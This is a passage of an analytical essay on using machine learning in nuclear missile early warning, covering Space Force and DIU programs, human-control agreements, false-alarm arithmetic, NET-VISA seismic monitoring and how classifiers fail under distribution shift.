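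Space Systems Command, which managed the purchase, and Space Operations Command, whose crews use the software, have both confirmed the acceptance and described gains in accuracy, but neither mentioned machine learning in its announcement. The evidence that machine learning is used in live American missile warning therefore comes from SciTec, which sells the software. The company doesn't specify which decisions depend on machine learning.

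Sensor fusion may also enter the warning chain through FORGE. In another Space Force article, *Sense, Make Sense, Win*, Sodders describes plans to add ground-based early-warning radars so that crews can correlate a satellite detection with radar data in one system. By early 2027, FORGE is due to support the 2nd Space Warning Squadron, whose round-the-clock mission the Space Force calls "no-fail". In September 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into nuclear command and control. Whether FORGE is an exception depends partly on whether missile warning counts as part of nuclear command or as an input to it.

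Northrop Grumman's software for removing false missile tracks has a clearer purpose, but its status is less certain. It won a Space Force competition in 2022 and had a budget of $5.4 million by late 2023. Sodders reports that Space Force personnel were tracking more than 6,500 potential missile events a month. At 1,200 false alarms per real event, about five or six of those would be real. The software assesses dozens of features in real time, including motion, speed and altitude. In a proof-of-concept study with more than 100,000 real and false tracks, it cut false tracks by 80% without discarding any real event.

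An 80% cut would leave about 1,300 false tracks a month, or 240 for each real one. Northrop Grumman's *Ground Systems*, an undated page on the company's website, gives the reduction as 70%, which would leave 360 for each real one. Either cut would save operators a great deal of work. The result on real events is harder to interpret, because Sodders doesn't say how many tracks in the study were real or whether the team tested the software on tracks not used in training. If the study had the same mix of real and false tracks as operations, about 83 of its 100,000 tracks were real. Losing none of 83 is statistically compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 3.5%.

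Accounts also differ on what happens to a track with a low score. Sodders describes operators seeing fewer false events. But John Stengel, who directs the Northrop Grumman business responsible for the system, told the defence news site C4ISRNET in January 2024 that it would flag a doubtful track and still present it to an operator for a decision. Operators who see every doubtful track can catch a real missile that got a low score, but they have just as many tracks to review. Hiding most of those tracks would save time, but operators would not see any real missile among the hidden ones. Stengel added that the developers would have to add new foreign weapons to the training data as they appeared.

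The Space Force planned to accept the software for operations by March 2025. Neither the Space Force nor the company appears to have announced its acceptance, and in November 2026 Agahi was still writing about what the software could do "if successful".

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, is at an earlier stage. Its solicitation, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, has responses due on 24 September 2026. The software should fuse live video, satellite imagery, radar data and classified intelligence reports, and attribute events to particular weapons or actors. Results should appear within five seconds of data arriving, with a goal of two. Each alert should include a confidence score, the reasoning behind it and a record of the data's sources. DIU will favour companies that can generate synthetic data on future threats and retrain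 their models automatically.

The alerts must support work with an analyst in the loop, with a human on the loop, or in "automated workflows". The software would also send its output straight to other machines running command-and-control processes. This is not automated retaliation, since the solicitation doesn't mention nuclear weapons and Peck places it in missile defence, where crews must quickly decide which targets to fire scarce interceptors at. But a two-second alert sent directly to another machine leaves no time for a person to question it, unless the designers add a pause. The same time pressure applies to the interceptors that the Space Force wants to put in orbit and demonstrate by 2028. Space Systems Command's *Space Force’s Space Based Interceptor Program to Counter Growing Speed and Maneuverability* calls for integrating AI with interceptors and tracking satellites, but doesn't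 explain what the AI would decide.

Some work is still at the research stage. In a 2020 award abstract for the US Missile Defense Agency, reproduced by Inknowvation, the contractor TSC describes prototype algorithms to stop powerful radars from tracking objects that pose no threat. TSC had shown that the approach was feasible on a stand-in for the real task and planned to validate it on measured and simulated radar data.

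There is less public evidence from China. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* surveys Chinese journals and military newspapers. The writers it surveys discuss using AI to screen early-warning data and suggest responses to commanders. One observer worries, like Messmer, that scarce training data would make the models unreliable. The writers discuss what AI could do, and the survey describes no Chinese experiment in recognising missiles. It also calls Beijing opaque about its plans, so the articles are weak evidence of what China's armed forces have built.

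### What promises of human control cover

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, an agreement Shanahan describes as nonbinding. He also cites a 2022 working paper for the United Nations that goes further. In it, the United States, Britain and France promised to maintain human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions about using nuclear weapons. The paper does not mention AI, but "informing" could reasonably include early warning. Officials removed similar wording from a draft of the US State Department's declaration on military AI before publication.

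In 2026, two members of Congress asked President Donald Trump to seek a commitment from Xi on human control of nuclear launches, according to The Hitavada's *Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes, say US lawmakers* (2026). Trump and Xi met in September and agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. After they met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a broader understanding that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

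Bessent's version covers both conventional and nuclear operations but does not define "major" or "involved". Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from the Perry World House research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, finds that governments have readily disavowed AI that launches nuclear weapons by itself but have not formally committed to renouncing it.

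A state could keep even a binding promise about launch decisions while using a classifier to filter the tracks its officers see, a fusion model to check whether two sensors agree, and a language model to brief the president. As officials have described them, the agreements between American and Chinese leaders don't limit error rates in warning, require that one sensor's data bypass the learned software, or guarantee leaders a minimum time to think. General Anthony Cotton, as head of Strategic Command, told senators in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" while keeping the AI subordinate to humans, and the agreements allow both.

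The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* questions what human control means if leaders depend on AI-generated assessments or need AI to keep up with events it has sped up. It recommends independent, periodic reviews of the safety of nuclear systems, including the effects of AI. These reviews would cover warning software as well as launch authority, but their value would depend on whether reviewers can find the cause of an error and predict what a correction will do.

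### Tracing faults and updating the software

In a threshold system, an engineer can usually find the rule that a false alarm satisfied, as with the Tornado in 2003. In a logistic classifier with two features, the engineer can see how much each feature contributed to a score. In a large neural network, the contributions run through so many weights that there may be no single faulty rule to find. Engineers can look for the features or training examples that most affected the score, but their explanation may be only approximate. The records of data sources that DIU wants would help them in this search.

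Changing a written rule has fairly predictable effects, but retraining a classifier can shift the score of any track, as it did for the aircraft in the earlier example. Engineers can run the archived tracks through the new version and look for changed verdicts, but this doesn't test kinds of track that the archive lacks. FORGE's managers told DefenseScoop (2025) that they expected to deliver new software once or a couple of times a year, so this problem will come up regularly.

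| | Threshold-based warning | Learned classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of the rule | Engineers write it | A training program fits it to labelled examples, and people choose the examples and the operating threshold |
| Typical error | A harmless signal satisfies a written rule, or a real missile falls below the limit | A track gets the wrong score because it resembles the wrong examples or none of them |
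| Tracing a fault | Usually possible for a sorting rule, harder for hardware and software faults | Often approximate, and the same hardware and software faults remain |
| Effect of an update | Mostly confined to signals that the changed rule covers | Can change scores for any track, so engineers have to retest everything |

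## The case that machine learning would reduce false alarms

Supporters of machine learning in early warning expect it to remove many false alarms and give people more time to examine the rest. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams argued in *The Unavoidable Technology* (2021) that AI could improve target identification and "prevent false positives or close calls". *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), a study for the US State Department, quotes this passage and adds that AI could examine more data in finer detail than people can, which might make warnings faster and more accurate. Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, think a well-trained system could distinguish incoming missiles from other objects and noise better than people can.

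The Chinese writers the Jamestown Foundation surveys also hope AI will sort real warnings from false ones, because they fear commanders will receive more data in a crisis than they can absorb. Sankaran, writing in War on the Rocks, imagines an algorithm that gives leaders compelling evidence that an alert is false when fear might incline them to believe the alert. The case doesn't depend on automated retaliation, which Hruby and Miller call highly risky and want states to avoid.

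### How learning could remove false alarms

The main technical argument is that a classifier can combine many weak clues. In the earlier threshold example, missile readings averaged 4 standard deviations above the noise. Suppose a classifier instead uses n features, each of which averages only 1 standard deviation higher for missiles than for harmless objects. If the features vary independently, their sum separates the two groups by √n standard deviations, so 16 features match the single sensor in that example, and 25 give a separation of 5. With the threshold set to detect 84% of missiles in both cases, going from 16 features to 25 cuts the false-detection probability from 0.00135 to 0.00003, more than fortyfold.

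The gain shrinks quickly when the features vary together. If every pair of features has a correlation of ρ, the separation is

√(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)).

With ρ = 0.1, 16 features give a separation of 2.5 and 25 give 2.7, and the separation can't exceed 3.2 however many features are added. Going from 16 to 25 now cuts false detections by only about 30%. Features from one sensor often vary together. For example, a passing cloud can distort a track's brightness, shape and apparent speed at once. A different kind of sensor adds more independent evidence. This is one reason Hruby and Miller expect more from AI that combines many sensors than from AI that processes one. They cite reports that NORAD was already working with the Defense Innovation Unit on such a system, called Pathfinder.

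A classifier can also learn when a recurring source of false alarms is likely to appear. Sunlight glints off a cloud towards a satellite only when the sun, the cloud and the satellite are at certain angles. A classifier trained on past glints, with the time and the satellite's position for each, could learn to give hot spots at those angles a lower score. An engineer would have to think of this rule before writing it, whereas a training program only needs enough labelled examples. However, a real missile launch seen at those angles would also get a lower score, so the system would need stronger evidence before reporting it.

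Hruby and Miller suggest comparing the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known launches from the same place. The American system already compared hot spots with recorded signatures in 1980, so machine learning would improve the comparison by using more features and allowing for normal variation between launches. Recorded signatures exist for ballistic missiles, but engineers would have to add simulated ones for newer or less tested missiles.

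The software that Agahi proposes for spotting faulty sensors could also help, since technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms. But data for this task is even scarcer, because few failures of warning systems have been recorded. McDonnell and colleagues describe how such software could instead cause a false alarm. If a headquarters loses contact with several sensors, the cause could be a technical fault or an attack, and the software could mistake a fault for an attack.

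Faster processing could also leave more time to check a warning. McDonnell and colleagues estimate that executing a launch order takes 5 to 15 minutes, so even a small saving matters. Messmer thinks that extra time for decisions could greatly reduce the risk of inadvertent escalation. But officials could instead use that time to alert leaders sooner. Hruby and Miller suggest that the system could alert leaders before a second sensor confirms a launch if a satellite detects it at a site where analysts had already seen preparations. This would give leaders the most time possible, but they would begin deliberating on the evidence of a single sensor. The Soviet exercise of March 1980 shows that a launch after visible preparations is not always an attack.

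### Gains in monitoring nuclear tests

The best public measurements of a learned system in a comparable task come from monitoring nuclear tests. An international organisation in Vienna collects data from about 120 seismic stations to check compliance with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. A program groups the stations' detections, as many as 90% of which are false, into "events" such as earthquakes and explosions, and analysts then correct the list. Global Association, the program in use since the 1990s, relies mainly on rules written by its designers. It missed nearly a third of the real events in the relevant range of magnitudes, and about half of the events it reported were false.

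Arora, Russell and Sudderth, in *NET-VISA* (2013), describe a program meant to improve on it. NET-VISA is a statistical model of how seismic waves travel and how stations detect them, with most of its parameters fitted to past data. For each possible event it multiplies several factors:

- a prior factor for how common such events are;
- for each station that detected a signal, a factor for how much better the event explains that signal than noise does;
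- for each station that detected nothing, the probability that it would have missed the event.

If the product is below 1, the program discards the event. Suppose the prior factor is 0.01 and three stations have detections that each contribute a factor of 50. The product is 0.01 × 50³ = 1,250, which looks convincing. But if five other stations each had an 80% chance of detecting such an event and recorded nothing, the program also multiplies by 0.2⁵ = 0.00032. The product falls to 0.4, so the program discards the event. Global Association lacks this check because it uses only the stations with detections. In June 1980, officers reasoned much as NET-VISA does when they dismissed the missiles on their screens because no sensor had detected any.

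Arora and colleagues fitted NET-VISA to two and a half months of data from 2009, with 8,313 events that analysts had confirmed, and tested it on a separate week with 832 events. NET-VISA missed 11.5% of them and the older program missed 30.3%, with the same proportion of false events. When a stricter threshold reduced the number of real events NET-VISA found to that of the older program, the share of its reports that were real was at least 38 percentage points higher. If half of the older program's reports were false, NET-VISA would have reported roughly one-seventh as many false events.

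The treaty organisation's data centre ran two tests of its own, with somewhat different criteria. One covered three months of normal activity in 2012, and the other covered the first 27.5 hours after the Tohoku earthquake began off Japan in March 2011. In the results below, a "false" event is one that matched no event in the analysts' final bulletin.

| | Real events | Missed by older program | Missed by NET-VISA | False, older program | False, NET-VISA |
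| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three months, 2012 | 7,898 | 1,977 | 1,084 | 6,537 | 6,761 |
| Tohoku, 2011 | 1,078 | 331 | 216 | 461 | 14 |

In the three-month test, NET-VISA missed 45% fewer events but produced 3% more false ones. After the Tohoku earthquake, false events fell by 97%. Arora and colleagues suggest this was because most of the aftershocks were fairly large and many stations detected them. The two results imply that a learned system's false-alarm rate can depend heavily on how strong the real signals are, so engineers can't assume that a rate measured under one set of conditions will hold under another.

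Some of the "false" events were probably real. The data centre's bulletin leaves out events that too few of its main stations detected, and analysts overlook others. Arora and colleagues compared NET-VISA with a national bulletin for the continental United States, which draws on many more stations. NET-VISA had detected 14.4% of the 132 events listed there, while the treaty organisation's analysts had found 3%.

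The data centre's use of the better program reflects the importance it places on not missing events. According to *Seismic events found by waveform cross correlation* (2021), missing even one event is very serious when monitoring nuclear tests. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (2026) reports that only about 60% of the events in the reviewed bulletin started from the older program's list, so analysts had to find the rest by other means. It makes sense for them to accept some extra false events, which each take an analyst a few minutes. A system that could trigger retaliation would need a much stricter threshold, and the three-month test did not measure NET-VISA at such a setting.

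More recently, Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues (2026) addressed false events directly in *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness*. They started with a set of automatically detected events, more than 58% of which experts had rejected. Their method measures how well each event agrees with a physical model of real events, including which stations should have detected nothing, and feeds a few such measurements into a simple classifier. Experts can then see which part of the evidence disagrees with the model. In simulations, the method could outperform strong standard classifiers, particularly with small training samples. That is encouraging for missile warning, where physical theory might make up for some of the missing data.

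Nuclear test monitoring and missile warning both use a sparse worldwide network of sensors to look for rare events among many false detections, and both can draw on well-understood physics. But analysts confirm hundreds of earthquakes a week, which gives a training program a constant supply of correct answers that missile warning lacks. Almost all of the measured gain also concerns earthquakes, because nuclear tests are too rare to affect the figures. Seismic analysts can also wait for results. NET-VISA processed its data in 30-minute windows, about as long as an intercontinental missile takes to arrive, and after the Tohoku earthquake it needed a machine with 160 processor cores to come close to keeping up.

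Northrop Grumman's software is much closer to the real task because it works on tracks from missile-warning satellites. In a proof-of-concept study, it cut false missile tracks by 80%. The evidence for it is thinner than for NET-VISA, whose developers published their method and whose users tested it independently on months of live data.

### What a tenfold cut would achieve

If learning reduced false alarms tenfold, from 0.1 a year to 0.01, the chance that an alarm is real in the earlier example would become

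0.000099 / (0.000099 + 0.01) ≈ 0.0098,

or about 1%. The effect is larger in a crisis. The table repeats the calculation for a tense month in which the chance of attack is 1 in 100.

| False alarms | Chance an alarm is real, ordinary year | Chance an alarm is real, tense month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One a decade | 0.1% | 54% |
| One a century | 1% | 92% |
| One a millennium | 9% | 99% |

In ordinary times, officers with the better system should still assume that an alarm is false. The improvement is valuable because it means one false alarm a century instead of one a decade. False alarms are also ten times rarer in a tense month, but people who know the system's record would have good reason to believe one that occurred then.

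The crisis figures are based on the peacetime false-alarm rate. If exercises, extra launches and unusual sensor settings made false alarms ten times as frequent in a crisis, the 92% would fall back to 54%. Officers who still used the peacetime rate would be far too confident that an alarm was real.

### Common nuisances and rare alarms

A tenfold cut in all false detections does not necessarily mean a tenfold cut in dangerous false alarms. Learning works best on nuisances that have occurred many times and that analysts have labelled. If such nuisances cause a share s of the serious alarms, and a classifier removes a proportion r of them, the fraction of serious alarms that remains is

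1 − r × s.

Even if the classifier removes 99% of the familiar nuisances, they must cause at least 91% of serious alarms (s) for it to cut those alarms tenfold. If s is 50%, the classifier only halves the number of serious alarms, and the chance that an alarm is real rises from 0.1% to 0.2%.

The American record from 1979 and early 1980 suggests that s can be low. A classifier might have made many of the routine conferences unnecessary. But even a perfect classifier of sensor signals could have prevented at most two of the four threat assessment conferences, because the other two began with false data inside the computers. Four cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that the mix of causes can be very different at the top of the warning chain. Earlier stages had already filtered out most of the ordinary false alarms, so unusual ones made up a larger share of those that remained.

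Supporters can reply that removing ordinary nuisance events helps people deal with the unusual ones. The Space Force's 6,500 potential missile events a month come to about one every seven minutes. An 80% cut would leave one every 33 minutes, giving operators about five times as long for each. This benefit holds if operators no longer have to review the discarded tracks and commanders don't cut the crew in response to the lighter load.

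The design of the seismic classifiers provides a better reply. Cohen and colleagues model only the real events, because false ones are too varied to describe. A missile-warning program built the same way could reject a false signal of a kind it had never encountered, as long as the signal didn't behave like a missile. Sunlight on a cloud, for example, produces no radar track. If the program also compared each command post's display with the raw sensor data, it might catch a fault like the one in June 1980. The approach would not help with a research rocket, which follows the same physics as a missile.

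A classifier that relies on past examples can also miss attacks, because it would give a lower score to a launch from a new site. NET-VISA limits this effect by reserving 0.1% of its prior probability for events spread evenly over the Earth's surface. A place with no history of earthquakes therefore gets a prior of at least a thousandth of the world average. In one event that Arora and colleagues analyse, a single station's detection contributed a factor of about 300,000, more than enough to offset a prior that low. Other unfamiliar features of an attack may be harder to allow for.

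The averages in the NET-VISA test also hide differences between kinds of event. Its advantage was greatest where information was scarce. Among events detected only by stations on one side of them, it found 77% and the older program found 49%, which supports the claim that combining weak evidence improves detection. For earthquakes more than 400 kilometres deep, however, it found about 17 of 31, compared with 20 for the older program. Arora and colleagues had assumed that earthquakes are equally likely at all depths, which put the model at a disadvantage in regions known for deep ones. They caution that there were too few deep events to be sure. Still, a system that is much better overall can be slightly worse in uncommon cases, which may be the ones that matter most in missile warning.

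### Whether fewer errors invite more reliance

The risk of mistaken retaliation is roughly the number of false alarms multiplied by the chance that leaders act on one. If there is one false alarm a decade and leaders would act on 1 in 1,000 of them, there would be one mistaken retaliation every 10,000 years on average. Reducing false alarms to one a century would lower that to one every 100,000 years. But if leaders also became more willing to act, and would act on 1 in 100 alarms, the risk would be the same as before.

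Such a change in behaviour could be rational. Outside a crisis, a tenfold cut in false alarms makes any given alarm about ten times as likely to be real. If leaders became ten times as willing to act on an alarm, they would be responding sensibly to the evidence. They would be more likely to answer a real attack, but mistaken retaliation would be as common as before. A state has to decide in advance whether it wants a more reliable response to real attacks or fewer mistaken ones. To reduce mistaken retaliation, for example, it could keep requiring confirmation from a second sensor even after the first one improves.

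People may also come to trust a system more than its record justifies. Hruby and Miller cite research in which people at first distrust a machine's recommendations but later accept them even against their own expert judgement, a tendency called automation bias. McDonnell and colleagues add that long-term, regular users of an AI system may stop looking critically at its output and notice only obvious failures. War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024) supports using AI to improve early warning, but holds that such systems must account for the limitations of both humans and machines.

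There has already been some pressure to rely more on machines. In February 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then the head of US Northern Command, told Congress that he favoured a human "on the loop" instead of "in the loop" for detecting nuclear missiles, to benefit from the machines' speed. His proposal did not cover the decision to launch. Russia's procedure, as Hruby and Miller describe it, sends an automatic warning to the leadership while a duty officer reports separately and can argue that the warning is an error and should go no further. This safeguard is useful only if the officer is willing and able to disagree with the machine.

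Fewer false alarms would also give officers less practice in recognising them. An officer who serves three years has about a 26% chance of experiencing a false alarm if they occur once a decade on average, and a 3% chance if they occur once a century. Exercises with simulated false alarms could make up for some of the lost experience if crews run them on equipment separate from the live warning system, unlike the tests of November 1979.

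## Attack conditions that the training data did not contain

No country has attacked another with nuclear missiles. The only nuclear attacks in war, on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, came from aircraft, before missile-warning systems existed. Engineers therefore have no sensor records of a nuclear missile attack and must train classifiers on substitute data. How a classifier would behave in a real attack depends on how closely the attack resembled that data.

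### What stands in for an attack

Test launches involve real missiles, but usually only a few at a time, in peacetime and observed by undamaged sensors. Space launches are common, but rockets heading for orbit follow different paths from missiles. Exercises can come closer to war, as when Soviet submarines fired four missiles in March 1980, but a large attack might involve hundreds. Conventional wars provide data on real attacks by shorter-range missiles, which is more useful for theatre warning than for strategic warning.

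Simulation can supply attack conditions missing from the recorded data, including a raid of a thousand missiles with half the sensors out of action. Someone has to decide how bright each missile is, where it comes from and what the attacker destroys first, so simulated data depend on assumptions about the enemy. The simulated raid on NORAD's screens in November 1979 looked like what officers expected of a Soviet attack, but nobody could check whether a real one would have looked the same.

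Horowitz and colleagues write that there is "zero actual data" on which signs reliably indicate an imminent pre-emptive nuclear strike. A state preparing to strike first may look much like one that fears a strike and is preparing to launch under attack. Horowitz and colleagues think machine learning could at best detect that some behaviour was unusual.

### Changed inputs and changed meanings

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it meets in use. Let x be the sensor data for an event and y the correct label. The probability of seeing the two together is

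P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x),

where P(x) is how often such data occur and P(y | x) is how likely each label is, given the data. Either factor can change.

When P(x) changes, the classifier receives inputs that were rare or absent in training. Statisticians call this covariate shift. Its causes include new missiles, damaged sensors, unusual weather and jamming. In a nuclear war, the first explosions could also disturb the atmosphere that later radar signals pass through.

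Such a change can make both kinds of error more common. In the earlier example, a threshold of 3 detected 84% of missiles and gave a false detection on 0.135% of looks. If jamming doubles the standard deviation of both the noise and the missile readings, and the threshold stays the same, detection falls to 69% and false detections rise fiftyfold, to 6.7% of looks.

Attack conditions can differ from the training data even when the missile is the same. Li, Kuang and colleagues (2026) argue in *HyTBE*, a paper on finding tiny targets in infrared images, that a detector learns the relation between a target and its background. A target that stands out against one background may be ambiguous against another, even if the detector has seen many similar targets.

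Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), which means that the same sensor data imply a different probability of attack. Suppose a state makes 50 test launches a year that look exactly like the start of an attack, and the yearly chance of an attack is 1 in 10,000. The probability that a given launch is an attack is about 0.0001 / 50, or 1 in 500,000. If in a tense month the state makes one test launch on average and the chance of an attack is 1 in 100, the probability becomes 0.01 / 1.01, or about 1%. This is about 5,000 times higher, but a classifier that uses only sensor data has to give both launches the same score because their sensor data are identical.

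Engineers could add the level of political tension as a feature, but crises are rare and differ from one another, so a training program would have few examples to learn how much weight to give it. The weight might even need to change sign. McDonnell and colleagues imagine a decision-support system that has learned in peacetime to treat a massive cyberattack as possible grounds for a nuclear response. In a war that had already killed thousands, an enemy that chose a cyberattack over another missile strike might be trying to de-escalate.

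### A missed missile and a meteor reported as an attack

The logistic classifier from earlier, with its starting weights for speed and climb, can both miss an attack and raise a false alarm without any fault in its code. Suppose it reports an attack when the score exceeds 0.5, and its sensors detect two kinds of object that were not in its training data. One is a new missile that flies on an unusually low path. The other is a large meteor, which is falling but moves much faster than any missile in the archive.

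| Track | Speed | Climb | Score | Score after one training step on the new missile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar missile | 2 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| New missile on a low path | 2 | −1 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Aircraft using its afterburner | 1 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Large meteor | 6 | −3 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The classifier misses the new missile because all the missiles in its archive climbed steeply. It gives the meteor a higher score than a real missile because faster objects in the archive were more likely to be missiles, and its formula gives speed the same weight even outside the archive's range of speeds.

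Adding more classes doesn't necessarily help. A typical neural network calculates a number for each class and converts these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. If the numbers for missile, aircraft and cloud are 1, −2 and −3, the network gives "missile" a probability of 94%. If they are −5, −8 and −9, the probability is still 94%, because it depends only on the differences between the numbers. The classifier therefore assigns even an object that fits every class badly to one of them, unless engineers add a separate way for it to decline.

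The last column of the table shows the scores if engineers obtain one example of the new missile and train on it, using the same step size as before. The missile's score rises but is still below the threshold. The scores for the aircraft and the meteor also rise, so repeated training on the new missile alone could allow the system to detect the missile but also cause a false alarm from an aircraft. States may disagree about whether that would be an improvement. Horowitz and colleagues report that Chinese officials worry most about missing a disarming attack, while American officials worry first about a false alarm.

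### Tests under changed conditions

Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a failure of this kind in 2021. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an experimental target-recognition program performed well on data from a sensor used to look for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When it then received data from another sensor, used to look for several missiles from almost directly above, its accuracy was about 25%, although it reported 90% confidence. Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm.

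By Simpson's account, the sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed in the test, although Military Times later described the 25% as the program's accuracy "in real conditions". Because these changed together, the test can't show which one caused the failure. Simpson also gave no figure for the program's accuracy under the original conditions. The case is good evidence that a classifier's accuracy can fall sharply when conditions change, but little evidence of how often this happens.

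More recent experiments change one thing at a time. In *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks only on simulated radar images to recognise ten kinds of vehicle, mostly military, and tested them only on real images. They took one 3D model of each vehicle from the internet and did not adjust it to match the test vehicles, since a military user might not have exact details of an enemy's equipment.

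Two simulators produced training images using the same vehicle models and materials. On a standard test set of 3,203 images, networks trained on one simulator's images were right 80.6% of the time, and networks trained the same way on the other's were right 86.4% of the time. They made about 620 and 440 mistakes respectively. Both simulators use the same basic approximations of radar physics, so a fairly small difference in modelling had a large effect. Training on both sets of images raised accuracy to 87.9%.

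*Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, a follow-up by Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026), varied only the simulated ground. Radar waves bounce between a vehicle and the ground beneath it, which changes how the vehicle looks in the radar image. Accuracy on real images was 77.9% when the simulation left out these bounces, 79.4% when it assumed flat ground, and from 82.3% to 86.4% across nine kinds of rough ground.

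The researchers could identify the better simulator and the best ground because they had real images to test on. Engineers simulating a nuclear attack have no such test, so if two simulators disagree, they may have no way to tell which is closer to the truth.

The conditions in these studies were also fairly easy. Every kind of vehicle in the test had appeared in training, the researchers knew the radar's characteristics, and the simulated viewing angles were within a few degrees of the real ones. Small departures from favourable conditions can greatly reduce accuracy. An earlier group had reached almost 95% accuracy by training on simulated images that closely matched the real vehicles, but accuracy fell to 66% when Camus and other researchers made the task slightly harder.

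In many of the remaining mistakes in the 2025 study, the networks confused similar objects. They classified 20% of the images of T-72 tanks as the older T-62. In missile warning, confusing two types of enemy missile might do little harm, but a research rocket and a missile can look just as similar, and mistaking the rocket for a missile could cause a false alarm.

Infrared detection is closer to what warning satellites do. In *Rethinking Representations for Cross-Domain Infrared Small Target Detection*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used three public collections of infrared images of tiny targets, 2,754 images in all. They trained each learned detector on two collections and tested it on the third. They also tested older, hand-designed filters. The table below shows results for one filter, which measures how much a spot contrasts with its surroundings, and for one neural network with and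 without their improvements. The first figure in each cell is the share of targets found, and the second is the false-alarm rate in wrongly marked pixels per million.

| Detector | NUAA-SIRST | NUDT-SIRST | IRSTD-1K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-written contrast filter | 91%, 26 | 59%, 186 | 79%, 136 |
| Neural network | 95%, 15 | 78%, 38 | 87%, 112 |
| Improved neural network | 97%, 2 | 83%, 32 | 90%, 42 |

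The neural network did better than the filter on all three image collections, even though it was tested each time on a collection it had not trained on. This suggests that learned systems don't necessarily do worse than written rules in unfamiliar conditions. But the network's false-alarm rate was more than seven times as high on one unfamiliar collection as on another.

Li and colleagues used the same three collections and the same design to test another network, and its false alarm rate varied far more. It wrongly marked about 8 pixels per million on NUAA-SIRST and 369 per million on IRSTD-1K, an average of half a pixel and 24 pixels per image. Someone who had tested it only on NUAA-SIRST would have had no reason to expect the result on IRSTD-1K, where it produced nearly three times as many false alarms as Fu and colleagues found with the hand-written filter.

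The choice of training data also affected detections and false alarms. When Fu and colleagues trained the network in the table's second row on NUAA-SIRST alone, it found 80% of the targets in IRSTD-1K, with 67 false pixels per million. When they trained it on NUDT-SIRST as well, it found 87% of the targets, with 112 false pixels per million.

### What each remedy assumes about the attack

A simulated training set is useful if the engineers have correctly modelled the weapon, the sensors and the attacker's plan. Combining simulators can help when their errors differ, as it did with the vehicles. It can't correct an assumption they all share, for example that an attack would begin with land-based missiles.

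Domain randomisation relaxes these assumptions. Engineers vary the conditions at random during training, rather than picking the most likely ones, and hope that the real conditions will fall within that range. When Camus and colleagues mixed all nine kinds of rough ground, individual networks averaged 86.5% on real images. This equalled the best result from a single kind of ground, without anyone having to know which kind was best. In a separate test on simulated images, networks trained on one kind of ground lost an average of 3.7 percentage points when the ground changed, while those trained on the mixture did about equally well on every kind.

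The ground in that test was new but came from the same nine types as in training, so the result shows that networks can cope with variation that engineers anticipated. Covering all the conditions of an attack is harder because many can vary at once. If the training data has a 90% chance of covering each of ten independent conditions, it has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of covering all ten.

Li and colleagues randomise real images by altering either the target or the background. In one comparison, this raised the share of targets found from 97.2% to 99.6% and cut the number of pixels wrongly marked as targets from 31 to 13 per million. The altered targets were brighter, dimmer, larger or differently shaped versions of those in the training images. The method assumes that a new weapon will look like a variation on an old one.

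Retraining on fresh data depends on the new weapon appearing before the attack and on somebody recognising and labelling it. That is a reasonable assumption for missiles that need many test flights, but less so for tactics, jamming methods and weapons that an enemy keeps back for war. McDonnell and colleagues make a similar point about a missile's guidance system, which might be trained on the enemy's peacetime defences and those its designers expect in wartime, then encounter different ones. Another approach uses a small set of real images to make simulated ones more realistic. This has produced accuracies of almost 95% for vehicles, but according to Camus and colleagues, it didn't work for kinds of vehicle missing from the real set.

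Checks based on physical constraints depend less on training examples. Once its motor stops, a ballistic missile above the atmosphere follows a path set almost entirely by gravity, so a program can reject an object that moves in any other way. This would work even for a type of ballistic missile that nobody had seen before. But the program would also reject a hypersonic glide vehicle, a real weapon that manoeuvres through the upper atmosphere after a rocket launches it.

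Some constraints that sound physical are patterns in the data. An image can be broken down into waves, each with a strength and a position, or "phase". Fu and colleagues found that their three image collections differed mainly in phase, and designed their network to correct for this. With one standard network, the correction and their other changes cut false pixels from 55 to 26 per million on average and raised the share of targets found from 87% to 90%. But no law of physics requires the next sensor's images to differ mainly in phase.

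### How threshold rules compare

Threshold rules also fail on inputs that nobody expected, as when the rising moon caused a false alarm at Thule. Their advantage is that engineers can often work out in advance how they would fail. Suppose the radar in the jamming example raised its threshold in proportion to the noise, as constant-false-alarm-rate detection does. If the noise doubled, the threshold would move from 3 to 6. False detections would stay at 0.135%, but the share of missiles detected on any one look would fall from 84% to 16%. The radar's designers could calculate this drop before any jamming began.

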